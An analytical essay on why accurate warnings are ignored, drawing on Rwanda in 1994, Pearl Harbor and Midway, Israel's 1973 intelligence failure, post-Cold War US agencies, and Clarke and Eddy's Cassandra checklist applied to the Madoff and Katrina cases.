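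Dallaire's cable was weak on several of these counts. He had been in Rwanda for less than three months, and a UN spokesman later said that officials thought he was "champing at the bit" and needed restraint. His force had no professional intelligence unit to check the informant's story. The subject line, "Request for Protection for Informant", did not mention the reported plan to exterminate people. The United States and other permanent members of the Security Council were pressing the officials in New York who received the cable every day to avoid another Somalia.

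In *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias* (2019), another chapter of the book, the three scholars extend Meyer's earlier point that some supposed warnings about Rwanda were not really warnings. They found that this was true of most of the sources that other writers cite, and they attribute the misreading partly to hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how foreseeable it was. The book's conclusion, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?*, argues that conflict research in general counts too many documents as warnings. Many of these were heavily hedged, or their authors had hidden the warning in routine reporting.

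Human Rights Watch, which compiled the signs from November 1993 onwards, reached the opposite conclusion, calling the warnings "many and convincing" and holding that decision-makers knew enough to understand that disaster lay ahead. The American embassy's record falls between the two. A diplomat recalls in The Foreign Service Journal (2019) that the embassy told Washington to expect massive political violence, but relied more on intuition than hard data and did not foresee the scale.

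Meyer and his co-authors have the stronger argument about what anyone could have known in January. Even after the genocide, judges at the international tribunal for Rwanda did not accept that the militia's weapons and training were meant for exterminating Tutsis, since they might have been for renewed war with the RPF. The judges also found that the informant had been wrong on some points, including a claim about his own training. But ambiguity explains less of what happened in April, when the killing had already started. *22 Years Later, US Still Classifying Bombshell Plan to Pull Peacekeepers Out* (National Security Archive, 2016) describes a cable the State Department sent on 15 April about the American decision to pull the peacekeepers out. Persuasion matters, but a more persuasive warning would probably not have changed what Washington was willing to risk.

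Casey Barrs, who studies how civilians survive wars, raised a different objection in a reply to the 2010 article. He praised its account of persuasion but thought it tied warning too closely to prevention by governments and organised civil society. People in danger also need warning so that they can hide, move their families or store food, which they can do whether or not a foreign government is willing to act. Barrs conceded that they too have to be persuaded in time.

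### Comparing failures with successes

Inquiries concentrate on failures, but Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, studied both failures and successes in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013). He compared Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway in June 1942, when American carriers were waiting for a Japanese fleet, and tested his findings on several smaller cases from the Cold War and after. He also compared terrorist attacks that succeeded, such as the 1998 bombings of two US embassies in East Africa, with a plot against New York that the authorities stopped in 1993.

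According to Jamie Sculerati's review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Dahl concluded that intelligence officers had information, analysed it and presented it before both Pearl Harbor and Midway. The main difference was that the commanders before Midway, above all Admiral Chester Nimitz, were ready to believe that a carrier attack was coming. In the terrorist cases, Dahl gave as much weight to the intelligence itself, which was often contradictory or too vague to act on, as to leaders' receptiveness. He found that, in general, prevention tends to need both precise tactical warning and receptive leaders, and that broad strategic warning is seldom enough.

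At Midway, the precision of the warning and the commander's willingness to take it seriously reinforced each other. Rochefort's codebreakers knew that the Japanese target was code-named "AF" and believed it was Midway, but officers in Washington disagreed. To test the codebreakers' belief, the garrison on Midway sent an uncoded radio message saying it was short of fresh water, and soon afterwards the codebreakers read a Japanese report that "AF" was short of water. A commander who takes a warning seriously can order a test like this one, and the result makes the warning more precise.

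Nimitz and Kimmel are not fully comparable, because Nimitz was already at war with Japan and had seen what its carriers could do, so he needed less persuading. It is also easy to call leaders receptive just because they acted. To avoid this, a historian needs evidence of the leader's attitude from before the decision, such as whether he asked for more information or trusted the officer who briefed him. Sculerati adds that Dahl's two groups of cases had different recipients. Military commanders are used to deciding on incomplete evidence, while law enforcement officials collect evidence for a trial and tend to set aside anything that would not stand up in court. Including terrorist attacks on military targets, such as the bombing of the USS *Cole* in 2000, might have separated the effect of the type of threat from the effect of the recipient, but Dahl left them out.

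If Dahl is right that it takes a precise warning to make leaders act, George and Holl's dilemma is worse, because precise warnings usually come late, when the easier responses are no longer possible.

### Why early warning still seldom produces action

Forecasting has improved since Rwanda, but the complaint that leaders do not act on warnings has changed little. *Warning Without Response*, by Monnier, Benett and colleagues for New York University's Center on International Cooperation, counts more than 60 armed conflicts in 2024. It describes officials who are busy with existing crises and ask for more certainty before they will deal with an "abstract" risk. Sometimes a forecast shows that violence is near, but nobody has the staff or money in place to respond. A model may also detect rising violence without revealing its causes, so its users do not know what to do.

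A 2024 International Monetary Fund paper estimated that each dollar spent on prevention returned 26 to 75 dollars in countries that had not yet had a conflict. Governments still spend little on prevention, and one likely reason is that most of the people who would benefit live in other countries. Call and Campbell (2018) point out in *Is Prevention the Answer?* that politicians find it difficult to persuade their own voters to support preventing violence in a distant country with no strategic importance. The estimate is also for prevention in general, so an official with one uncertain warning cannot tell from it whether the money would be well spent in that case.

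A former Defense Intelligence Agency officer, writing in The Cipher Brief, blames inaction on officials' incentives. A policymaker who acts on a warning that proves wrong suffers visible consequences, while the blame for a missed disaster is shared with colleagues and predecessors. He adds that many leaders have had little practice turning a probability into a decision, and that no office is responsible for getting a warning from the analyst to the person who must act.

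A numerical example makes his point about blame exact. Suppose that evacuating the town below the lake would cost 2 million dollars and avert 40 million dollars of flood damage. The town would then gain, on average, from evacuating whenever the chance of a flood is above 5%. But if the mayor expects as much blame for a needless evacuation as for ignoring a warning of a real flood, she protects herself best by waiting until the chance is above 50%. If the chance is 15%, she therefore has a reason to avoid an evacuation that would benefit the town.

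The officer's essay is opinion, and his best example also supports a simpler explanation. The company he worked for at the time moved its staff before Russia invaded Ukraine, while governments held back their strongest measures. The company had to decide whether to move some employees or leave them in danger, which is much easier than deciding how to deter a nuclear power.

Monnier and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on thresholds that trigger a response, along with flexible funds to pay for it. A threshold would help the mayor because she could say that she had followed the rule. The trade-off between misses and false alarms would remain, because somebody still has to choose the threshold, and a low one may lead to frequent over-reaction.

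### Dismissal or a reasonable choice

Critics can say this view explains very little. If "lack of political will" means only that leaders did not act, it restates the event. Governments also receive far more warnings than they can act on. When a joint Rwandan delegation asked for a large force in September 1993, the Secretary-General told them about the demands for troops in Somalia and Bosnia and about the UN's financial crisis. Meyer, Otto, Brante and De Franco criticize writers who assume that preventive action is always desirable. Action in one place uses resources that could have been used elsewhere, and it may replace one danger with another. It may also create moral hazard, for example if rebels take greater risks because they expect foreigners to rescue them.

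The United Nations (1999) inquiry did use the phrase "lack of political will", but it had evidence beyond the outcome, including how the Security Council narrowed the mandate and how hard the UN found it to get troops. The responses officials refused are also informative. A government that refuses a response that needs many resources may have judged the threat too unlikely to justify it. But scarce resources do not easily justify also refusing responses that need few, including those that would have improved its information. By that test, one can at least defend the decision against the raid, but not the treatment of the informant. The test does not apply to Boutros-Ghali, who by his own account did not see the cable until later and so made no choice about it when it arrived.

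Reluctance to act is also hard to separate from doubt about the evidence, because reluctance can produce doubt. Faustin Twagiramungu, the opposition politician who put the peacekeepers in touch with the informant, had "total, repeat total, confidence" in him in January 1994, when the informant's story damaged Twagiramungu's rivals in the ruling party. Three years later, when he had fallen out with the RPF and was living in exile, Twagiramungu told the Belgian Senate that the informant was a "little bandit". Dobbs thinks the change reflected Twagiramungu's political fortunes more than anything he had learned about the informant. Officials in Brussels and New York who doubted the story also had reasons to hope it was false.

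## The view that organisations reject warnings that contradict their beliefs and routines

Some scholars argue that a correct warning can fail because of the organisation that receives it. The organisation's members share assumptions about the threat, have similar backgrounds, and follow procedures they developed for earlier dangers. Able and honest people may therefore reject the warning even when none of them has a reason to hope it is false, and the people who replace them may do the same.

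Research after Wohlstetter moved towards this view. The Israeli research institute INSS (2025) notes that studies of the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, the Chinese attack in Korea and the 1973 attack on Israel found that reliable warnings had existed. If so, noise alone does not explain why governments rejected those warnings.

### Israel's "conception" in 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about two in the afternoon on 6 October 1973, the holy day of Yom Kippur. Israel had captured territory from both countries in 1967. Its military relied heavily on reservists, who needed notice to reach their units. Eli Zeira, the director of military intelligence, did not give notice of war until about 4.30 that morning, and he expected it to start at six in the evening. More than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

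Israel's official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), found that military intelligence had received many warning reports in the days before the October 1973 war. Its analysts misjudged them because they held rigidly to what Israelis came to call "the conception". They believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force, and that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt.

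The conception rested on good sources, and for a while it was probably correct. But in 1972 President Anwar Sadat of Egypt switched to a plan for a limited war, in which his army, protected by its air defences, would take some ground in the Sinai Peninsula to force a political settlement. He no longer needed the aircraft that Israeli analysts were waiting for Egypt to acquire.

Because the analysts believed Egypt was not ready for war, they attributed its build-up along the Suez Canal to exercises like those it had held there before. They read the Syrian build-up as defensive. The commission found that deployments of this size and posture had no precedent, but once the analysts had explained a report, they no longer counted it as evidence against their belief. The belief also reduced the search for new evidence, because Zeira saw little need for extra measures that might have revealed more.

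Israel's leaders did not know that, on the eve of the war, five of the six senior analysts of Egypt and Syria in the research department thought war certain or highly likely. The paper the leaders received listed many warning signs but concluded, in its fortieth paragraph, that the probability of war was low. No other body in Israel produced intelligence estimates, so ministers had nothing to compare it with. American intelligence agreed that the enemy was only exercising, which gave ministers false comfort. Shmuel Bar, a former senior Israeli intelligence officer, explains in *Intelligence and the “Unknown Unknown”* (2025) that the Americans had accepted this view from Israel and then passed it back as their own.

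Elazar, the chief of staff, lost his credibility over the alarm of May 1973, which had also seemed to confirm the conception. In the usual account, Israel carried out an expensive partial mobilisation, while Zeira doubted the reports of a coming attack and gained standing when none came.

*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013), a study of government and general staff minutes, disputes this account. It argues that the leaders did not think war was imminent that spring, and that they called up reservists for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. They were worried because Libyan Mirages and Iraqi Hunters had reached Egypt in April, which met the conception's condition about air power. The government then told the army to prepare for war by the end of the summer. If this is right, the false alarm in May explains less than people think, but the failure in October is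 harder to excuse, because the analysts returned to the conception after its condition had already been met.

### Who proposes the hypotheses

Israeli analysts had at least considered the war that came, but an organisation may never think of the right hypothesis. Milo Jones and Philippe Silberzahn argue in *Constructing Cassandra* (2013) that this happens at the CIA because of its identity and culture, including a homogeneous workforce, a preference for secret sources over open ones and a strong drive for consensus. They apply the argument to the Cuban missile crisis, the Iranian revolution, the collapse of the Soviet Union and the attacks of September 2001.

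These traits can reinforce each other. People with similar educations and careers tend to find the same futures plausible, so they ask similar questions. Collectors then look for answers to those questions, and their reports make the questions seem well chosen. Bar calls this the streetlight effect, after the story of a man who searches for his keys only where the light is good. When the draft is reviewed, an unusual hypothesis also has to survive objections from colleagues who had not thought of it themselves.

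Jones and Silberzahn also distinguish secrets, which are facts that somebody knows and hides, such as the range of a missile, from mysteries, which are questions that nobody can yet answer. An agency that values stolen information will be better at uncovering secrets than at assessing mysteries.

Protests against the Shah of Iran, an American ally, grew through 1978. In August, a CIA assessment judged that Iran was not in a revolutionary or even a pre-revolutionary situation. Five months later the Shah left the country, and the exiled cleric Ruhollah Khomeini returned to lead a new state. A spy could not have learned from the Shah in August how the protests would end, because the Shah himself did not know. An analyst could have learned more by studying the mosques and bazaars, where Khomeini's supporters passed round his sermons on cassette tapes. According to Bar, Western services did not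 cover this side of Iranian society and relied on the Shah's own security service, SAVAK, which was unlikely to tell foreigners that it had failed at its main task.

Bar thinks many services repeated the mistake before the Arab uprisings of 2010, as Morell says the CIA did. Few of the same officers could still have been working thirty years later, so the repetition is good evidence that a habit can outlast the people who have it. Evaluators at the International Monetary Fund later described similar habits among its economists before the 2008 financial crisis.

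The Iran case is weaker evidence for Jones and Silberzahn's claims about the CIA in particular, because Bar lists the British, French and Israeli services among those that misjudged Iran, and they recruited different people. The simpler explanation is that all of them depended on the same poor source. A review in a CIA journal, also titled *Constructing Cassandra* (2017), complains that Jones and Silberzahn show little understanding of intelligence work and lean on secondary sources. The journal has an interest in the matter, but the book's choice of cases is a problem regardless. Unlike Dahl, Jones and Silberzahn chose only surprises, so they cannot show that the agency's culture was weaker, or did less harm, when the CIA was right.

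### Why agencies keep preparing for the last threat

An agency may understand a new danger and still not reorganise to meet it. In *Spying Blind* (2007), the political scientist Amy Zegart argues that the CIA and the FBI adapted little to terrorism after the Cold War because employees resisted change, politicians and career officials gained little from reform, and a divided system of government gave opponents many chances to block it.

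Zegart's main evidence is how agencies responded to proposals for reform. Between 1991 and 2001, twelve unclassified studies of American intelligence and counter-terrorism made 340 recommendations for reforming the agencies. In *9/11* (2007), a blog post about the book, Zegart reports that 268 of them, or 79%, led to no action. The agencies fully carried out only 35, mostly suggestions to study a problem further. About 84% of the recommendations concerned information sharing, cooperation between agencies, priorities, or the recruitment of human sources. Official inquiries later blamed weaknesses in these areas for the missed chances of 2001.

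Zegart offers the count as an answer to the charge of hindsight bias, and it is a good answer to the extent that the studies came before the attacks. But her four headings are broad enough to fit almost any intelligence failure. The count also does not show how many recommendations deserved adoption, or what share of its commissions' proposals a government usually carries out. Because a proposal to share information better is not a warning of an attack, the figures explain why agencies were slow to change more directly than why they ignored a particular warning.

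The explanation of the slowness is more persuasive. In *Implementing Change* (2011), Zegart points out that a company that fails to adapt may go bankrupt, but an intelligence agency seldom fears closure. The people in charge rarely stay long enough to finish a reform. CIA directors after September 2001 had served two years on average, against seven for company chief executives. Staff below them fall into what organisation theorists call a competency trap, in which they keep using a once-successful routine because they are good at it. An analyst with twenty years' experience of Soviet missiles has little to gain from starting again as a junior expert on a terrorist group. Money does not seem to be the main obstacle. Zegart notes in *I Spy a Problem* that the agencies adapted badly in the 1990s, when their budgets fell, and are adapting badly to new technology today, when their budgets are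 higher than ever.

A routine can also lead an organisation directly to reject a warning. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol argued that cold would damage the rubber seals in its rockets, based on how seals had looked after earlier flights. NASA expected numerical analysis and had never set a minimum launch temperature, so its managers saw no need to set one overnight. The seals failed and the shuttle broke apart.

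Even without bias or bad routines, how an agency divides its work can determine whether it gives a warning. Zegart reproduces an example by Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond in which nine analysts each watch one kind of terrorist group in one region and report whether its activity is increasing.

| | Region A | Region B | Region C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups linked to al-Qaeda | Yes | Yes | No |
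| Groups linked to Iran | Yes | No | Yes |
| Other groups | Yes | No | No |

Three analysts report to each of three bureau chiefs. A chief tells the director of a concern if at least two of the chief's analysts share it, and the director warns the president if at least two chiefs are concerned. If the agency has a bureau for each region, only the chief for Region A is concerned, and the president receives no warning. With the same analysts' views but a bureau for each kind of group, the chiefs for al-Qaeda and Iran are both concerned, and the director warns the president.

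But this does not mean agencies should organise by kind of group. If the signs of an attack were concentrated in one region but spread across several kinds of group, regional bureaus would produce the warning and bureaus organised by kind of group would not. An agency that reorganises after a failure may therefore catch a repeat of the last attack but miss one that leaves a different pattern, which fits Betts's doubts about reform.

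### Situational and fundamental surprise

Whether an organisation accepts a warning also depends on how much it has to give up to believe it. In 1983 the Israeli scholar Zvi Lanir distinguished situational surprises from fundamental ones, a distinction that Itai Shapira (2025) uses again in *Early Warning Revisited*, a study for the Israeli army. In a situational surprise, the victim lacked one fact, such as the day of an attack, but the event fits the victim's picture of the world. A fundamental surprise shows that the picture was wrong. If the mountain country drains its most dangerous lakes and another bursts, the surprise is situational, but it is fundamental if the engineers had believed that the loose rock could never give way.

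The distinction matters to people giving warnings because advance knowledge prevents a situational surprise but itself causes a fundamental one. *Fundamental On Situational Surprise*, a study of a computer failure at an American hospital, attributes this point to Lanir. Someone who hears the date of an expected attack learns one more fact, but someone who hears that a basic belief is false has to go through the shock at once, because of a report that may be mistaken. In 1973, Israeli officers who believed the warnings would also have had to believe that Egypt no longer feared their air force enough to delay an attack.

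Lanir called the 1973 war a fundamental surprise because it showed Israelis that their view of their own strength was wrong. Bar calls it situational because Israeli intelligence watched the Egyptian and Syrian armies more closely than anything else, and he reserves "fundamental" for cases such as Iran. Lanir's test is more useful for judging how hard a warning will be to accept, while Bar's is more useful for judging how long an agency will need to recover, since it took years to understand Iran's new rulers.

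Organisations also tend to treat a fundamental surprise as a situational one afterwards. One hospital's computer system was down for 67 hours. Staff replaced a failed part but could not restart the system because, unknown to them, an old project had changed the permissions on the start-up files. The computer department concluded that it did not understand its own system. Most of the hospital remembered the outage as a broken part, and the hospital's review produced 104 lessons that were mostly local and technical. Similarly, an inquiry can identify the memo that went astray without correcting the belief that caused it to be misdirected.

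### In defence of shared assumptions

Every organisation needs assumptions, and most of the time they help. *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War*, an article in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, argues that the conception was a flexible working assumption of the kind everyone uses, not a dogma. An analyst who reopened every question each day would never finish a report. An office that assumes the next military build-up will not lead to war will usually be right, as Betts's Foreign Office researcher was.

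Zeira told the commission that he would keep the assumption until new facts undermined it, which was sensible, and that he was relying on certain excellent sources to provide those facts. These sources appear to have been listening devices hidden in Egypt. Critics say that he refused to have them switched on until a few days before the war, and then only for a few hours, because he thought an attack unlikely and did not want to risk losing them. He denied it. If the critics are right, he relied on the assumption when deciding whether to test it. Israel's leaders then took the lack of alarming news from the devices as reassurance. The officers at Midway, by contrast, tested their belief before relying on it, by sending the false message about fresh water.

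A commander can also keep the assumption but prepare in case it is wrong. Shmuel Even (2019), in *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, finds that Elazar put the regular army on high alert on 5 October and reinforced the front, although Zeira rated war very unlikely. The Agranat Commission thought the size of the opposing forces alone should have led Elazar to recommend calling up some of the reserves at the start of that week.

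### How to tell a rigid belief from noise

Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether an organisation rejected good evidence or received bad evidence. Suppose that analysts put the chance of war at 2%, and that each of five new reports is three times as likely if war is coming as if the enemy is only exercising. If the reports are independent, together they raise the chance to about 83%. An office that makes the error described by the organisational view assesses each report separately against the original 2%, gets about 6% every time, and dismisses all five. But one large exercise would produce troop movements, radio traffic and supply convoys at once, so five reports of such activity would provide little more evidence than one, and an estimate of about 6% would be reasonable.

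The most important reports are therefore those that an exercise could not explain. On the night of 4 October, Israeli intelligence learned from intercepts that the families of Soviet advisers were leaving Syria. Zeira later testified that this troubled him because he had no clear explanation for it. It is hard to blame noise for his branch still rating war improbable the next day.

Other evidence favours the noise view. *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*, a *Jerusalem Post* article based on the commission's declassified records, reports that at least 93% of Egypt's officers did not know of the attack two days before it. So most Egyptians whom Israel could overhear believed what they said about an exercise. One famous warning is also unclear. King Hussein of Jordan met the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, in secret some weeks before the war, but Brookings'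 *Enigma* notes that people still disagree about exactly what he told her.

Another test is the direction of an organisation's mistakes, which should vary if noise causes them but stay the same if a fixed belief does. Israeli military intelligence failed to foresee that Sadat would go to war, and when he flew to Israel in 1977 to begin a peace process, it still thought that he might be planning a deception. Both times it expected him to go on as before, which fits a fixed belief, but two cases are too few to settle the matter.

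Comparisons between countries help less in identifying the cause. Azar Gat (2024), in *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, finds that every attempt at surprise in the twentieth century succeeded, though Midway looks like an exception unless one counts only attacks that open a war. If Gat is broadly right, the main cause of surprise cannot be the peculiar culture of one agency, but it could be noise or the kind of assumptions that all organisations need.

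It is more useful to compare offices that saw much of the same evidence but held different assumptions. In 1973, the intelligence departments of the Israeli navy and the army's Northern Command had less secret information than Zeira's analysts. The navy's department watched the Egyptian fleet, Northern Command's watched the Syrian reinforcements, and both concluded that the enemy was preparing for war. Noise alone doesn't easily explain why people with fewer good sources did better. But an office that watches one front may always be quicker to expect an attack there, so historians would also need to know how often these two had raised false alarms before.

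## The view that ignored warners share recognisable traits

In 1973 the Israeli navy's analysts read the signs of war better than Zeira's did. If some warners are reliably better than others, a government could look for them before a disaster. Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, who both served on the US National Security Council, think this is possible. In *Warnings* (2017), they study experts who correctly predicted disasters but whom officials ignored, and argue that these people and their circumstances have enough in common for others to recognise the next one. They call such an expert a Cassandra, after the Trojan princess in Greek myth who foresaw disasters but whom nobody believed.

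Wohlstetter and Betts doubted that officials could reliably pick out the true warning from the evidence. Clarke and Eddy argue that officials can also learn from who gives a warning and how others react to it.

### How Clarke and Eddy built their checklist

Clarke and Eddy started from disasters, having noticed that investigators usually found an expert who had seen the disaster coming. They asked friends, colleagues and specialists about the pattern and chose seven cases: Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident, mining disasters in West Virginia, the rise of the terrorist group ISIS, Bernard Madoff's fraud and the 2008 financial crisis. In an interview with Big Think, Clarke said they excluded people who had premonitions and people who predict disasters all the time and are occasionally right.

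They drew 24 criteria from these cases, sorted them into four parts and called the set the Cassandra coefficient. They then applied it to seven warnings current in 2017, on subjects such as asteroid impacts, sea-level rise and artificial intelligence. The names below come from Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, a blog post by a professional investor, and many of the definitions come from Control Global, a trade publication for engineers.

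| Part | Criterion | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The warning | Response availability | Somebody could do something to prevent or reduce the harm. |
| | Initial occurrence syndrome | Nothing like it has happened before, so people doubt that it can. |
| | Erroneous consensus | Experts wrongly agree that the risk is low. |
| | Magnitude overload | The size of the problem overwhelms people. |
| | Outlandishness | The danger sounds like science fiction. |
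| | Invisible obvious | People overlook the danger because it is too obvious. |
| The decision-makers | Diffusion of responsibility | Nobody clearly has the job of responding. |
| | Agenda inertia | Leaders concentrate on the plans they already have. |
| | Complexity mismatch | Leaders lack the technical knowledge to understand the warning. |
| | Ideological response rejection | The available response conflicts with leaders' political beliefs. |
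| | Profiles in cowardice | Leaders fear looking foolish if the disaster does not come. |
| | Satisficing | Leaders do something, but too little, and consider the matter closed. |
| | Inability to discern the unusual | Leaders cannot tell realistic warnings from unrealistic ones. |
| The warner | Proven technical expert | Other specialists recognise the warner's expertise. |
| | Data-driven | The warning rests on data, which the warner has often collected. |
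| | Off-putting personality | The warner's manner alienates people. |
| | Orthogonal thinker | The warner approaches the problem from an unusual angle. |
| | Questioner | The warner doubts accepted views. |
| | Sense of personal responsibility | The warner feels obliged to act on what the data show. |
| | High anxiety | The warner worries more than most people. |
| The critics | Scientific reticence | Scientists will not draw the conclusion without the usual standard of proof. |
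| | Personal or professional investment | Critics would lose money, work or standing if the warning were true. |
| | Non-expert rejection | People without the relevant expertise dismiss the warning. |
| | "Now is not the time" fallacy | Critics say that the problem can wait. |

Users of Clarke's method for judging warnings score each part as high, medium, low or absent (The Washington Times, 2017). Clarke considers the warner the most important part. In an interview with Big Think, he described the typical Cassandra as an internationally recognised expert who has never predicted a disaster before and who usually runs the programme that collects the data. He also looks at whether critics find fault with the data or reject the warning out of hand. In a talk reported in MIT News (*Why we should welcome warnings*), he said that real Cassandras repeatedly ask other experts to prove them wrong.

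### Harry Markopolos and the Madoff fraud

Harry Markopolos was an analyst at Rampart Investment Management in Boston when his supervisor asked him to study the strategy of a competitor, Bernard Madoff. According to Boston College's *Googled*, Markopolos could not reproduce Madoff's returns from what he had learned about Madoff's trades in stocks and options. Madoff also seemed to make money whether the market rose or fell. Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with money from later ones.

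In 2000, Markopolos took his suspicions to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. According to his account, quoted in Brokers Advocate's *Madoff whistleblower's inside the SEC story* (2009), he sent that first submission through Ed Manion, a former trader and portfolio manager who worked in the SEC's Boston office and whom he considered the only person there with the right background to understand it. Clarke says that Markopolos went to the SEC six times with formulas, projections and charts, but that the officials he met were lawyers who did not follow the mathematics.

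The authorities arrested Madoff on 11 December 2008. The following February, Markopolos told a congressional subcommittee that his evidence in 2000 should have been enough to stop the fraud while it was below 7 billion dollars. The Los Angeles Times article *Lawmaker says SEC hindering House's Madoff probe*, which reports his testimony, puts the potential losses at 50 billion dollars by the time of the arrest.

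Markopolos had an obvious interest in saying that his evidence was good enough, but the SEC's own inspector general largely agreed with him, finding that the agency had received "more than ample information" in detailed complaints over the years (reprinted in Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC's Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure*). Corruption does not seem to explain the failure. The inspector general's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* found no evidence that improper connections to the Madoff family influenced the staff who examined or investigated the firm.

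So the SEC did look into Madoff but missed the fraud. Clarke and Eddy would call this satisficing, and the warning failed at the last of the stages described earlier.

### Ivor van Heerden and the New Orleans levees

Ivor van Heerden used models of storm surges to warn what would happen to the New Orleans levees if a strong enough hurricane came, but he could not say when one would. In the terms used earlier, he gave strategic warning. Markopolos, by contrast, said that a crime was already happening, which an investigator could check.

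According to The Washington Times, the federal emergency agencies did not listen to warnings from van Heerden's centre at Louisiana State University. One obstacle, which Clarke calls initial occurrence syndrome, was that New Orleans had never before flooded as badly as it did in 2005.

Clarke has described the forecast in slightly different ways. In the Penn Gazette he set the threshold at a hurricane as strong as Katrina, but he told Big Think that the forecast concerned a Category 4 or 5 hurricane, the two strongest categories. Katrina had weakened to Category 3 by the time it reached Louisiana, so if the second version is accurate, the levees were even weaker than the forecast implied. Either way, the forecast was right that the levees were too weak, which was the point that mattered for a response.

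### A warning heeded at one Japanese plant

Fukushima comes closer to allowing a comparison between ignored and heeded warners. Before the March 2011 tsunami, many people apparently warned that Japan's precautions did not account for evidence of a very large tsunami in 869. The Washington Times identifies Clarke and Eddy's Cassandra as the director of Japan's Active Fault and Earthquake Research Center, whose warning the nuclear authorities did not heed. But Bayesian Investor notes that at another nuclear site, people believed a warner and protected the site adequately.

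Both warnings were about the same danger, but only one succeeded. The only difference Bayesian Investor could find in the book's account was that the successful warner seemed more confident, or perhaps louder. If that is right, the difference helps explain why one warning persuaded people, but it doesn't help officials tell a true warning from a false one, since people can also be loud and confident when they are wrong.

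### Whether the score measures truth or neglect

Clarke and Eddy say that the coefficient suggests how likely a person's warning is to be accurate but at risk of being ignored. Accuracy and the risk of being ignored are separate things, and readers have disagreed about which one the score measures. Freedenberg, in a review also titled *Warnings*, describes it as a way to assess the risk that decision-makers will ignore a prediction. Clarke has said that it helps show who is right and who is merely an alarmist.

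Many of the 24 criteria bear only on whether a warning will be ignored, not on whether it is true. Suppose somebody warns that a machine hidden inside the Moon is about to pull the Moon into the Earth. The warning would score high on many criteria because it is outlandish and unprecedented, the scale of the disaster is overwhelming, and no government department has the job of responding. Officials would still be right to ignore it. The criteria that bear on truth mostly concern the warner, especially the warner's expertise and data.

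Some criteria are also circular. A scorer can call a consensus "erroneous", a delay a "fallacy" or a response too small only if they already believe the warner is right. Scorers who believe a warning will therefore score it higher, and the higher score will then seem to confirm their belief.

Clarke says that Cassandras become more strident because people ignore them. If so, their off-putting manner is partly an effect of neglect, and a mistaken warner whom officials ignore for years may become just as strident. ABC News' *Madoff Whistleblower Slams SEC* (2009) quotes Markopolos as saying that the SEC would "roar like a mouse and bite like a flea", but by then he had spent nine years trying to expose Madoff.

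Clarke's test of whether critics can fault the data is more promising, but it can detect only errors in the data. He says that critics of the climate scientist James Hansen, who expects faster sea-level rise than the UN's climate panel does, never call his data wrong but object that he makes "leaps of faith" from them. Clarke attributes this objection to scientific reticence and counts it in the warner's favour. But critics would make the same objection to a warner who drew the wrong conclusion from sound data.

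### The missing comparison group

Clarke and Eddy chose their seven Cassandras because the warnings had proved right. Their book therefore offers some evidence of how common the traits are among correct warners, but very little on how common they are among experts who were wrong. An essay from AIER, an American economic research institute, makes the same objection to the writer Michael Lewis, whose heroes also made unusual forecasts that came true. Lewis did not choose them at random, and most people who foresee terrible things turn out to be wrong.

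One of the book's Cassandras predicted the near-collapse of the bank Citigroup in 2008. Bayesian Investor, who reviewed the book, says from professional experience that thousands of similarly competent people claim something is wrong with some company, either to attract attention or to move its share price. The reviewer ignores most of them because the warnings that prove right look too much like the ones that prove wrong.

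Suppose that a government receives 1,000 warnings, of which 20 are true, and that 18 of the 20 correct warners have the Cassandra traits. Without the checklist, the chance that a given warning is true is 2%. If the warner passes the checklist, the chance depends on how many of the 980 mistaken warners would also pass.

| Share of mistaken warners with the traits | Mistaken warners who pass | Chance that a warner who passes is right |
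|---|---|---|
| 90% | 882 | 2% |
| 30% | 294 | 6% |
| 5% | 49 | 27% |

The checklist is useless in the first row, even though nearly every correct warner passes it. Most warners who pass in the last row are still wrong, but the checklist is very informative there. The cases of seven correct warners cannot show which row is closest to the truth.

Clarke says that Cassandras have typically never predicted a disaster before. This trait might help officials tell a Cassandra from a habitual alarmist, but it would also leave them with no past forecasts to judge the warner by. Clarke and Eddy do not apply the rule strictly. Hansen had already told Congress in 1988 that people were changing the climate, and Big Think notes that Laurie Garrett, the journalist who appears in the book as a Cassandra on pandemics, had published *The Coming Plague* in 1994.

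### Scoring Madoff, and scoring a threat twice

A checklist based partly on Markopolos's case should at least fit that case. Bayesian Investor tested this by marking whether each criterion supported the warnings about Madoff.

| Part | Supports the warning | Clearly does not | Unclear, probably does not | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The warning | 1 | 2 | 3 | Low |
| The decision-makers | 3 | 2 | 2 | Moderate |
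| The warner | 5 | 1 | 1 | High |
| The critics | 1 | 3 | 0 | Low |

The reviewer concluded that the book's advice would have meant giving the warnings about Madoff somewhat low priority. This was partly because warnings score higher on the checklist when the threat is unfamiliar and nobody is clearly responsible for it. Ponzi schemes were nothing new, so initial occurrence syndrome did not apply, and responsibility was not diffuse because the SEC plainly had the job.

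The reviewer wrote the scoring partly to make fun of the criteria and expected Clarke and Eddy to disagree with some of the marks. Clarke and Eddy could also answer that the warner matters most, and Markopolos scored high on that part. But the verdict then depends on how much weight the user gives each part.

The reviewer was also unsure about complexity mismatch, because the SEC did not need to understand Markopolos's mathematics. It could have noticed that many experts disbelieved Madoff and asked them for simple ways to catch him lying. The earlier rule for acting on a doubtful warning leads to the same advice. If a proper inquiry had cost 1 million dollars and prevented 7 billion dollars of losses, it would have been worthwhile if the chance of fraud was above about one in 7,000.

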